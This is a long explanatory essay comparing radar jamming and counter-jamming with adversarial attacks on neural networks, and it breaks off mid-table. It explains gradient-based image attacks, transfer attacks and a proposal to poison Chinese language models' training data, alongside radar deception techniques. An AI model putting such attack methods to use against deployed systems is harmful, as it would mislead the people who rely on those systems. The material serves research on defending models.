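# Jammed Radars and Fooled Neural Networks: How Far Electronic Warfare Is a Guide to Contests over Machine Learning

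## The comparison between jamming radars and fooling neural networks

Electronic warfare is a contest over radio and radar signals in which one side jams or deceives the other's sensors, and the other side changes them so that they work again. Some military analysts take its history as a guide to attacks on machine learning, in which somebody alters an image or a sound so that a computer program misidentifies it. The objection is that a jammer exploits known physics and a known design, so the radar's engineers can work out a repair. Someone who fools a neural network exploits patterns that the network learned from data. Nobody specified those patterns, and other networks may share them.

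### What a radar measures, and how an enemy interferes

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and detects the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, and cover the distance to the target twice, so a delay of t seconds between pulse and echo means a range of R = ct/2. An echo that arrives after one millisecond has come from about 150 kilometres away. The radar measures the target's speed from the frequency of the echo. A target approaching at speed v raises the frequency by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength, because of the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. At a wavelength of three centimetres, an aircraft approaching at 300 metres per second raises the frequency by 20 kilohertz. The radar finds the target's direction with an antenna that concentrates the energy in a narrow beam, so the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target.

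Noise jamming is the crudest way to interfere with a radar. The enemy transmits noise on the radar's frequency to bury the target's echo. Success depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the jammer's power in the radar receiver divided by the echo's power. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the range, R, because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. Noise from a jammer aboard the target travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the range. The ratio is therefore proportional to R², and it falls by three quarters when the aircraft halves its distance to the radar. Within a distance that engineers call the burn-through range, the radar can detect the target despite the noise.

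Deception jamming takes more knowledge. The jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy. Delaying the copy produces a false range, changing its frequency produces a false speed, and timing it to enter through the antenna's sidelobes (the weak beams beside the main one) produces a false direction. Chaff, a cloud of metal strips or metal-coated fibres, produces false echoes without a transmitter. These techniques are called countermeasures, and a change to the radar that defeats one is called a counter-countermeasure. For example, chaff soon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a radar that measures the Doppler shift can discard the slow echoes and keep the fast ones.

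### What a network learns, and how an attacker misleads it

A neural network turns an input, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, into an output, such as a score for each label in a list. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the multipliers are the network's weights, which make up most of its parameters. According to *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a machine learning model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions.

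To train a neural network, a computer runs labelled examples through it, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many times. The designers choose the network's layout (its architecture), the data and the loss, but they don't set the weights by hand. Lohn points out that this procedure cannot separate the patterns the designers wanted from others that happen to be in the data.

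An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a trained model errs where a person would not. The usual recipe turns the arithmetic of training around. The attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. In the fast gradient sign method, which NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes as a single step of optimisation, the whole attack fits on one line:

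x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how steeply the loss rises with each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only the direction, up or down. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. With ε = 4/255, each pixel value can change by at most four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

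Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, repeats small steps of this kind and adjusts the image after each one to keep the total change within the budget. Lohn used it on a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered stone building at Georgetown. MobileNetV2, a common image classifier, labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a reasonable label given that it has no category for universities. It labelled the altered photograph a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. The attack ran on a graphics processor that Google provides for free.

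Lohn had the classifier's weights, which made the attack a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. He can send the model trial inputs and study its outputs, or he can build a surrogate model for the same task, compute a white-box attack against it, and try the result on the real target. If the result fools the target too, the attack transfers. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

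### Who draws the comparison

The fullest military version of the comparison discussed here comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied attacks meant to hide objects from the sensors of the US Department of Defense, and found many of them impractical to design and carry out. As background, they describe the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when Allied and Axis engineers quickly countered each other's radio and radar devices. They draw the lesson that a military should be quick to notice when the enemy has beaten a capability, withdraw it, and issue a new one. They expect both sides in a future war to fail often, and the side that reacts faster to gain the advantage. They fit this lesson to the "observe,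 orient, decide, act" loop of the American strategist John Boyd, and roughly estimate how long each step would take.

This is a claim about organisations, and it could hold even if radars and neural networks fail for different reasons. It assumes that a replacement exists and lasts long enough to be worth issuing. Zhang and colleagues think that it usually does, since a defender who has discovered an attack can often easily update the model against that specific example. Lohn, who also co-wrote the RAND report, had written two years earlier that defenders often cannot patch machine learning vulnerabilities as they patch ordinary software, and that even well-trained models have seemingly endless imperfections. Both can be true, because retraining may fix the flaw that the enemy used last week but leave many others. The usefulness of the wartime precedent would then depend on how long each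 repair works.

A looser version of the comparison concerns language models. In *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece in the defence trade publication C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro starts from "Window", the British name for the strips of aluminium foil that blinded German radars. He proposes that the United States pollute the data behind Chinese models in the same way, for example by giving weapons ambiguous names that are already common on the internet. The comparison is weak because Window cluttered what a radar received without changing the radar, whereas polluted training data would change the model itself, an attack that specialists call poisoning. De Caro also describes radar as a way of extracting patterns from a very large database, but a wartime radar did not learn from data, so it could not be poisoned.

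In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2024) groups attacks on AI with smokescreens, thermal camouflage and the jamming of radar and satellite navigation, because all of them exploit a weakness in the target. For example, a laser-guided bomb needs a clear line of sight, and a drone needs its communication signals. Kwik argues that the weakness peculiar to machine learning is its reliance on data, and that the inputs that cause it to fail can make no sense to a human being. A model might cope with a heavy snowstorm and then fail over a bumper sticker. Kwik leaves the reasons for such errors outside the scope of his article. Without them, his contrast is weaker than it may look, because a pattern that surprises people may still have a cause that an engineer could find.

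### Engineered and learned failures

An engineered failure is one that engineers can trace to a part, a rule or a physical property of a designed system, while a learned failure comes from numbers that a network learned from data and no designer specified.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a failure in an engineered system. In 1991 an error in the timing software of a Patriot missile battery kept it from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Engineers can follow the explicit rules of such software and check whether it will behave as they intend. A neural network's behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of learned parameters, and inspecting the code does not reveal what the network will do. The paper is mainly about whether the largest AI models pursue the goals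 that people set for them, and it limits this claim about inspection to networks of sufficient scale and complexity. An image classifier aboard a drone may be far smaller and perhaps easier to study.

The two definitions classify failures by origin, not by how hard they are to repair, and a single system can suffer both kinds. A drone, for example, may miss a tank because its camera resolves too little detail or because of its classifier's weights. On the question of repair, the most recent of these sources mostly supports the objection. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, the systems that produce text or images. They judge many of these only partly patchable because they arise from statistical learning rather than a discrete mistake in the code. But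 they also compare the persistence of these weaknesses to that of certain architectural flaws in traditional computing, which suggests that designed systems can also have faults that nobody manages to remove completely.

### Four questions inside the objection

The phrase "a known design" doesn't specify who knows the design or how useful that knowledge is. It raises four questions, which can have different answers.

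A defender who has the drawings of his own radar usually understands how it behaves, but having the full design of a neural network doesn't give him the same understanding. He can have the exact value of every weight and still be unable to tell from those numbers how the network will behave.

Jammers and attackers of neural networks also differ in what they know about their targets. A jammer's crew has to discover a radar's frequencies and pulse patterns, which its owner hides. Many militaries keep their radars on fixed frequencies and low power in peacetime so that listeners learn little. The attacker of a network may have a perfect copy of it or know nothing about it, and in a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who knew nothing still did most of the damage that one with a perfect copy did. The attacker also doesn't have to understand the network, because he can use the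 formula above to find which way to change each pixel without knowing why the change works.

Another question is whether anyone can explain the failure. For chaff the explanation is short: metal strips reflect radio waves, and a radar that relies only on the strength of an echo cannot tell them from an aircraft. For the altered image of Healy Hall, Lohn could have printed every multiplication that led from the pixels to "triceratops", but the printout, though correct, would have been useless. A useful explanation names something an engineer could change and predicts which other inputs will fail. Researchers may or may not have one for a given network, regardless of what the defender and the attacker know about its design.

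People most easily exaggerate the contrast between jamming radars and fooling neural networks when they consider whether one attack works on many systems. Chaff strips cut for one wavelength disturb every radar that works near that wavelength, so shared weaknesses are not unique to machine learning. The difference, if there is one, is in how well an attacker can predict which systems an attack will affect. With a list of radar wavelengths, the attacker can predict which radars the chaff will disturb. For neural networks, NIST cites several papers reporting that different models learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, the dividing lines between one label and another. This overlap helps explain why attacks transfer between models, but it is much less help in predicting which models an attack will fool.

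A defender faces these questions in a single incident. When his sensor misses a vehicle or reports one that was never there, he looks for the cause, then works out who could repeat the attack and which other systems it would fool. He makes a repair and tests it against an opponent who knows about it. He also has to test both the attack and the repair in the field, since an alteration that works on the pixels of a stored image may stop working when it is printed, seen from a distance or poorly lit. He can then judge whether he can keep up with the enemy from one round to the next.

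## Tracing and repairing a deceived radar

Radar engineers can often work out from the cause of a failure how much a change will help before anyone builds it, although the enemy can usually do the same calculation. Noise jamming is the simplest case, because one equation describes the failure, the repair and the enemy's response.

### Noise and the burn-through range

Strong noise from an aircraft puts a solid bright line on the radar's display, which shows the operator the jammer's direction but not its distance. Weak noise is harder to diagnose. The US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) warns that an operator may mistake it for a fault in the radar, because every receiver produces some noise.

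Suppose the target carries its own jammer. The radar transmits a power Pt through an antenna with gain Gt, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in its beam. At range R the power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πR², so each square metre at the target receives PtGt/(4πR²). The target's radar cross-section, σ, is the area in square metres that would return the same echo if it scattered all the power it caught evenly in every direction. The echo spreads over a second sphere on its way back and reaches the radar with a power per square metre of

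S = PtGtσ / (4πR²)²

The jammer has power Pj and antenna gain Gj, and its noise makes only the return trip:

J = PjGj / (4πR²)

Noise and echo come from the same direction and enter the same antenna, so the antenna's receiving properties cancel in the ratio of the two, and so does the wavelength. What remains is the jamming-to-signal ratio:

J/S = 4πR² · PjGj / (PtGtσ)

Setting the ratio to one gives the range at which noise and echo are equally strong, R = √(PtGtσ / 4πPjGj). For a 100-kilowatt radar with a gain of 35 decibels (a factor of about 3,160), a target of five square metres, and a jammer whose power times gain is one kilowatt, that range is about 355 metres. At any greater distance the noise is stronger, so a one-kilowatt transmission blinds a radar with a hundred times the power until the aircraft is almost overhead. The burn-through range is usually somewhat longer, since noise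 that only equals the echo may not hide it. In one of the handbook's examples, the noise has to be four times as strong as the echo to hide it, which would double the range here to about 710 metres.

This calculation assumes that all of the noise falls within the narrow band of frequencies that the radar's receiver accepts, and the repair is to make that assumption false. If the radar changes frequency from pulse to pulse, over a range 100 times as wide as that band, and the jammer's crew cannot tell which frequency comes next, they have to spread the noise over the whole range. Only a hundredth of it then enters the receiver, so the ratio falls by a factor of 100. Because the ratio depends on the square of the distance to the target, the engineer knows before ordering any parts that the point of equality will move out by a factor of ten, to about 3.5 kilometres.

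The engineer knows the gain from the repair more accurately than the range itself. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a naval weapons textbook, points out that burn-through range is never constant in practice. An aircraft or ship can reflect a thousand times more power from one side than from another, which by the equation changes the range by a factor of about 32. The range also depends on how well the radar is maintained. But the target's cross-section is the same before and after the repair, so it cancels when the engineer compares the two ranges, and the factor of ten holds even if nobody can say whether 355 metres was right.

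To push the radar back to 355 metres, the enemy needs 100 times the power, which is difficult for an aircraft with limited room for heavy transmitters. He could instead fly a separate jammer nearer to the radar. At a tenth of the target's distance from the radar, the jammer's noise arrives a hundred times stronger, so an unmanned aircraft with the original transmitter could make up the whole loss if it stayed in line with the target and survived. He could also sweep a narrow band of noise quickly back and forth across the radar's frequencies. Each frequency then receives the full power some of the time, but the radar may recover between sweeps.

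The defender can also locate a jamming aircraft without removing the noise. Two radars some distance apart each show a line towards the aircraft, which is where the lines cross. Some missiles steer towards the source of the noise. Jamming with noise therefore hides an aircraft's range but reveals its direction, which is one reason for the enemy to try something subtler.

### Range gate pull-off

A tracking radar that has locked on to a target accepts only signals that arrive within a short interval around the time the next echo is due. Engineers call this interval a range gate. It shuts out unrelated pulses and moves with the target.

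In range gate pull-off, a jammer aboard the target pulls the radar's range gate away from it. The jammer first returns a copy of each radar pulse with as little delay as possible, so that the copy overlaps the true echo, and raises the power until the copies are much stronger than the echo. The radar's automatic gain control reduces the receiver's sensitivity to prevent an overload, and the true echo falls below the noise. The jammer then delays each copy slightly more than the last, and the gate follows the stronger pulse away from the aircraft. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent range, by the formula R = ct/2. When the jammer switches off, the gate is left around empty sky, and the radar has to search for the target again. If the radar finds it, the jammer repeats the cycle.

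The defender sees a track recede smoothly and then vanish, and nothing looks broken while this happens. It happens because the tracker is designed to follow the strongest pulse in the gate and to treat that pulse's delay as a measure of distance. An engineer looking for a fix can therefore ask what a true echo has that the copy lacks.

Masters (1981), in *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation*, a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, describes two ways to counter a jammer that sends back copies of a radar's pulses. One uses the jammer's response delay, which lets the start of the true echo reach the radar before the copy. If the delay is a tenth of a microsecond, this early part of the echo corresponds to 15 metres of range. A radar that tracks the leading edge of the combined pulse, instead of its peak, keeps tracking the aircraft.

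The enemy's next step is to predict the pulse instead of waiting for it. If the radar transmits at regular intervals, the jammer can calculate when the next pulse will arrive and send a long "cover" pulse that begins before the true echo and ends after it, so the leading edge the radar receives comes from the jammer. The defender can reply by varying the interval at random, so the jammer cannot predict the next pulse. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) reports that engineers typically regard false echoes nearer than the target as impractical, on the assumption that the radar varies its pulses and waveforms. Defenders can check whether their own radar does this.

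The other answer is to compare two measurements of speed. A radar can calculate a target's approach speed from successive ranges and also measure it from the Doppler shift. Suppose an aircraft approaches at 300 metres per second while its jammer adds one microsecond of delay every second. The false echo's range then shrinks by only 150 metres per second. If the jammer changes only the delay, the echo's Doppler shift still corresponds to 300 metres per second. No real object produces such a disagreement, so the radar can reject the echo.

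A better jammer changes the delay and frequency of its copies together. At a wavelength of three centimetres, a speed of 150 metres per second corresponds to a frequency shift of ten kilohertz, so the jammer lowers the frequency of each copy by that amount as the delay grows. *AWSPNet* (2025), a paper on recognising jamming signals, lists this combined range and velocity pull-off alongside simpler versions that alter only range or only velocity. If the radar also compares the phase of successive pulses (the position of the wave within its cycle), the jammer must control phase too, which Masters considers difficult.

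The false echo also has to accelerate like an aircraft. Suppose the radar rejects any track that accelerates at more than 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity. A false echo that starts at the position of an aircraft flying steadily then needs more than six seconds to move a kilometre away. The attack still works, but the defender knows the least time it can take and can use that time to notice the deception or fire.

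A human operator may do better than any of these circuits, because he can see one blip move away from another and stay with the original. *Countermeasures* calls switching to manual tracking the simplest remedy, but adds that people track less smoothly than machines, so missiles and shells miss by more. The jammer can therefore save the aircraft even if it does not deceive the operator. Automatic trackers may be able to avoid this loss of accuracy. The method in *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* uses a branch of mathematics suited to tracking an uncertain number of objects. According to the paper, it detects pull-off, withstands several attacks at once, and tracks no worse than before when there is no jamming.

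### False directions and monopulse

Many early tracking radars found a target's direction by conical scanning. The beam points slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and circles around it, 25 times a second in the German Würzburg radar. A target on the axis returns a steady echo, but the echo of a target off the axis swells and fades once per turn, and the moment it is strongest shows which way the antenna must move. Motors turn the antenna until the echo is steady.

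The pulses that reach the target strengthen and weaken in the same way, so a jammer can record the pattern and transmit the inverse, with a strong signal when the radar's pulses are weak. The combined signal is then strongest when the beam points away from the target, and the motors drive the antenna in the wrong direction. An exact inversion is hard because it requires setting the jammer's power precisely. According to Masters, most jammers of this kind therefore switch on when the pulses are weak and off when they are strong.

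Engineers first tried to hide the scanning pattern by keeping the transmitted beam still and scanning only with the receiving antenna. The target then received steady pulses, and the enemy could learn nothing about the scan from them. The enemy responded by varying the jammer's power at a rate that rose and fell across the range of likely scanning rates. Each time the rate matched the radar's, the jamming disturbed the radar for a while. This was less effective than copying the pattern, but it worked because the radar was still comparing the strengths of echoes that arrived at different moments, and a jammer can change the strength of its signal from one moment to the next.

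Monopulse removes that cause. The antenna receives through several beams at once, pointing in slightly different directions, and the radar compares what a single pulse produces in each. Let g₁ and g₂ be the sensitivities of two beams in the direction of the target, and A the strength of the arriving pulse. A simple comparison is

(Ag₁ − Ag₂) / (Ag₁ + Ag₂) = (g₁ − g₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

The strength A cancels, so the result depends only on the direction that the pulse came from, however the jammer varies its power. This is the most complete of the radar repairs described here. Because the algebra holds for any signal strength, the repair defeats every trick that relies on varying it, including those not yet invented.

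The algebra assumes that the pulse comes from one place. A wave from a single distant source reaches the radar with a nearly flat front, square to the direction of the source, and a monopulse radar in effect turns to face that front. Cross-eye jamming distorts the front using two antennas mounted as far apart as possible on the aircraft, for example at the wingtips. Each antenna retransmits the pulse that the other has received, and the jammer reverses the phase of one copy so that its crests coincide with the other's troughs. The two waves largely cancel in the direction of the radar, and the front of what remains is sharply distorted. The radar turns to face this distorted front and so points away from the aircraft. The crossed connection keeps the distortion aimed at the radar as the aircraft manoeuvres, because both signals always travel the same total distance.

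Sources disagree about how well cross-eye jamming works. Masters calls it effective when describing it as a countermeasure, but "only marginally effective" when recommending monopulse as a defence. The two signals must be closely matched in strength and opposite in phase, as *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) explains, so they mostly cancel and the jammer wastes most of its power. Simpler methods exploit the same assumption. Two jammers within one beam can transmit alternately, so that the antenna swings between them, or two aircraft can fly so close together that the radar tracks a point between them.

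An engineer could have foreseen the problem without an enemy exposing it, because reflections from different parts of an ordinary aircraft also interfere with each other and make its apparent direction wander. This effect is known as glint, and Masters describes cross-eye as a way of producing it deliberately. The repair again follows from the cause, since radars in different places receive the distorted wave from different angles. The survey notes that networks which combine the tracks of separate radars inherently cope better with deception, but it also cites a proposal for two cooperating jammers to attack such a network.

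### Weaknesses that nobody designed

In all three cases the enemy exploited the way the radar was supposed to work. But a radar can also have weaknesses that don't appear in its drawings. Masters lists three more ways of jamming a monopulse radar, each of which depends on an imperfection in the hardware.

Image-frequency jamming exploits a common type of receiver, which mixes the incoming signal with a signal of its own and keeps the difference between the two frequencies. If the radar works at 10.00 gigahertz and the receiver's own signal is at 9.97, the difference is 30 megahertz. A signal at 9.94 gigahertz gives the same difference, so the later circuits process it as if it were the radar's own echo, but its phase is inverted. A monopulse radar that compares phases will then turn its antenna the wrong way. A filter ahead of the mixer is meant to block the unwanted frequency, and the attack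 fails if the filter is good enough.

Skirt jamming uses a signal slightly off the radar's frequency, at the edge of the band that the receiver's filters let through. Monopulse needs receiving channels that respond identically to a signal, and near the edge of the band they may not. The mismatch between the channels then looks like a difference in direction. Cross-polarisation jamming exploits the antenna's response to polarisation, the direction in which a radio wave's electric field vibrates. An antenna meant for one polarisation also picks up a little of the one at right angles to it, usually with a distorted pattern of sensitivity. A signal with the wrong polarisation can therefore produce a false direction, but it must be powerful because the antenna still receives the true echo normally.

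The designers didn't intend any of these responses, so a designed radar differs less sharply from a network full of accidental patterns than the objection suggests. Still, an engineer can predict some of the responses from the drawings better than others. The image frequency follows from subtraction, so the engineer can calculate it before the radar is built. But the engineer has to measure exactly how much of it leaks through a particular filter, and how two supposedly identical channels differ after years of service.

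An engineer can find a flaw on the bench without understanding it. He can feed a test signal into the receiver, step its frequency across the radar's band and far beyond, and note every frequency that produces an output. A sweep from 2 to 18 gigahertz in steps of one megahertz takes 16,000 readings, which is tedious but feasible. He can also rotate the antenna in front of a transmitter and repeat the test with the other polarisation. The search is practical because only a few properties of a radio signal affect the radar: its frequency, strength, polarisation, direction and timing. Combinations of these properties, and signals that change over time, multiply the work, so even a careful bench test leaves gaps.

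The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division works through such a measurement for another accidental weakness. A receiver should transmit nothing, but the signal it generates for mixing can leak out through the antenna and help an enemy find the ship or aircraft. The calculation starts from the leakage the Navy permits at one nautical mile and converts it to a limit for an instrument whose antenna is two metres away, about 1.3 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). In the example the instrument reads 3.2 picowatts, so the equipment fails. Only a few parts could cause the fault, so a technician can replace a connector or improve the shielding, then repeat the measurement to check whether the repair worked.

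A test can reveal only the faults that its setup exposes. Masters describes a Navy laboratory that tested jammers and warning receivers with a signal generator able to imitate up to 1,000 transmitters, about 300 of them at once. The generator fed its signals in behind the antenna, so these tests would have missed a fault in the antenna itself, and the Navy measured antennas separately. Flight tests followed on a range with simulated versions of known and projected enemy systems, which would not have included an attack that nobody had projected.

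Computer models have a similar limit. In *Electronic Attack of a Dual Band Radar*, Essop (2014) simulated a radar that transmits on two widely separated bands at once and had a reputation for being hard to jam. He modelled the radar's pulses, the enemy's interception of them and the false echoes, concluded that an enemy could attack the radar effectively, and proposed ways to protect it. This is good evidence that engineers can find weaknesses in a design by reasoning about it. But a model contains only the behaviour that somebody has put into it, so a leaky filter would not appear unless the modeller had thought of that fault.

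Protective circuits can also be weaknesses. Automatic gain control protects a receiver from overload, but range gate pull-off exploits it to make the true echo disappear. According to the handbook, cross-polarised signals can also upset the circuits that surveillance radars use to suppress jamming. The enemy can study whatever a repair adds to the radar, just as he studied the original.

### Causes that engineers can calculate but not remove

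Engineers may understand a radar's weakness without being able to remove it. A noise jammer's signal travels only one way, which gives it an advantage that *Countermeasures* calls "leverage". Engineers can express this advantage exactly, as the R² in the equation for J/S. They can offset it with more power, a more concentrated beam or frequency hopping, but they cannot remove it as long as the radar depends on an echo of its own transmission.

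If a radar's transmitter and receiver stand in different places, the R in the equation becomes the distance from the transmitter to the target. The distance from the target to the receiver cancels, because noise and echo both travel it once. When a missile homing on a ground radar's echo approaches an aircraft that carries a jammer, the echo and the noise therefore get stronger at the same rate, and the missile gains nothing. Moving the transmitter closer to the target does lower the ratio of noise to echo.

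Other repairs limit the harm without restoring what the radar has lost. Many radars report a target whenever the signal rises above a threshold, and jamming can trigger so many false reports that it overwhelms the computer processing them. A constant-false-alarm-rate receiver raises the threshold as the noise increases. This keeps false reports at a tolerable level, but weak true echoes no longer reach the threshold. According to *Countermeasures*, the effect in severe jamming can be the same as turning the receiver off.

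The chapter also notes that designers can program an automatic processor only against kinds of jamming they already know about, so a new kind may defeat it. For that reason, it rates a skilled operator as the most important counter-countermeasure. The algebra of monopulse is an exception because it rules out a whole class of attacks in advance, but even there the enemy found an assumption that the algebra had left unstated.

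## Finding out why a neural network was fooled

After an attack, the owner of a neural network has better evidence than a radar crew would have. The owner can inspect every weight and rerun the altered image as often as he likes, getting the same wrong answer each time. So when people call the network opaque, they can't mean that its owner lacks access to it.

He lacks a short explanation of the cause that also predicts attacks he hasn't seen, as the equation for the jamming-to-signal ratio does for noise jammers. A gradient is just as exact, but it describes the network's behaviour only near a single image. To alter a photograph of a bridge, Lohn would have had to repeat the calculation he made for Healy Hall, and he couldn't have learned from either result what the two attacks had in common.

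Opacity in this sense depends on the available theory, so it can shrink as the theory improves. Researchers have proposed several explanations of adversarial examples since 2013.

### Blind spots and small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They started with an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce a label l of their choice:

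minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Solving this problem approximately produced changes that were hard to see but made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a range of pictures "ostrich".

Random changes of the same size don't have this effect. On handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different layout or different training data, so the failures were not an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues called the failures "blind spots" and pictured them as small pockets among the possible images, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. A defender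 can expect more failures from this description but can't use it to work out where they are or why they exist.

Some researchers suspected that deep networks failed because they were extremely non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the image, w the list of weights and η the attacker's change, the new sum is

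w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker can raise every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lower every one with a negative weight by ε. The weighted sum then grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, raises the sum by about 5.9. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel, and the sum would typically change by only about 0.015. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the sum if the attacker matches their signs to those of the weights.

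Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if neural networks behave almost linearly, one step along the gradient should be enough to fool them, and the fast gradient sign method takes that step. When it could change each pixel by up to a quarter of full brightness, it caused one network to misread 89.4 percent of handwritten digits. They also applied it to a purely linear model that told 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. For such a model, the method involves no approximation and gives the most damaging change within the limit. Yet it is hard to see what the pattern of changes has to do with 3s and 7s. An engineer can therefore understand a model's arithmetic completely and still be unable to make sense of an attack on it by looking at the changes.

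Large networks are only partly linear. Many use a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is exactly linear within a small region of possible images and bends at the region's edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding every bend on the straight line between two images. Under the linear explanation, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lay in different regions, and that the output bent significantly more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

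The attack still works, because the network's output can rise steeply overall even if it bends slightly many times along the way. The linear explanation is therefore useful for designing attacks, but it only partly explains what causes them. It also doesn't explain why training produced these particular weights, so a defender can't use it to predict which directions will be dangerous in a network he hasn't examined.

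### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

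E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E stands for the average over all images. The feature is also robust if the agreement survives the worst change δ that the attacker's budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature with an average agreement of 0.5 helps the classifier on ordinary images, but if an attacker can lower that agreement by 0.8, to −0.3, the feature misleads the classifier under attack. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from useful ones that an attacker can reverse.

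Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training a network on images with wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

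If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gets 10 percent right. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, it got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. In a harder version, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that every dog image had the label "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes from these images would have done worse on the real test, because it would have called every dog a cat. The new network still got 43.7 percent right, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify cats, even though people don't see them.

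One objection is that a calculated alteration might carry a little of the visible appearance of a cat, and that the network might have learned from that. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy when the labels were random. Leakage is a much less likely explanation when the wrong labels are fixed, because learning from the visible features would then lead the network to wrong answers.

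In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, not just the training procedure. If a defender discards a fooled network and trains a new one on the same photographs, the new one will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, so he can't rely on retraining as he could rely on moving a radar to a new frequency. Ilyas and colleagues think this overlap helps explain why attacks transfer from one network to another.

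The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't exploit useful patterns and from which a new network can't learn anything. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful at all, and points out that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with models trained on labelled images. That doesn't invalidate the result with the wrong labels, but the patterns may be less useful to networks trained in other ways.

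The engineer also doesn't get a list of the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues show that the patterns exist and that a network can perform well using them alone, but their evidence is a test score, which doesn't identify the patterns. They argue that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. An engineer might settle instead for an explanation in terms of the network's geometry, which need not match anything a person would recognize.

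### More features than dimensions

A layer of a neural network holds a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions in this space. Features in perpendicular directions don't disturb each other, but the space has at most d directions that are all perpendicular. A network can store more than d features if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and the disturbance it causes is called interference. Interference does little harm as long as few features occur together.

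Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that the conditions for this interference are common. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, picks one of 1,000 labels using only 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using 4,096 numbers.

A network with five classes and two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Suppose it represents the classes by five arrows of length one in a plane, 72° apart. It multiplies each arrow by the evidence for its class and adds up the results to get a single point. To read out the score for a class, it measures how far this point lies along that class's arrow. If aᵢ is the evidence for class i and θ the angle between two arrows, then

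score of class c = a_c + Σ aᵢ cos θ(i, c), summed over the other classes

With evidence of 1.0 for class 1 and none for the others, class 1 scores 1.0, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the remaining two −0.81. The answer is correct, and by symmetry it would be correct for each of the other classes too. Now add evidence of 0.65 for class 3:

| Class | Direction | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
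| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 72° | 0 | 0.51 |
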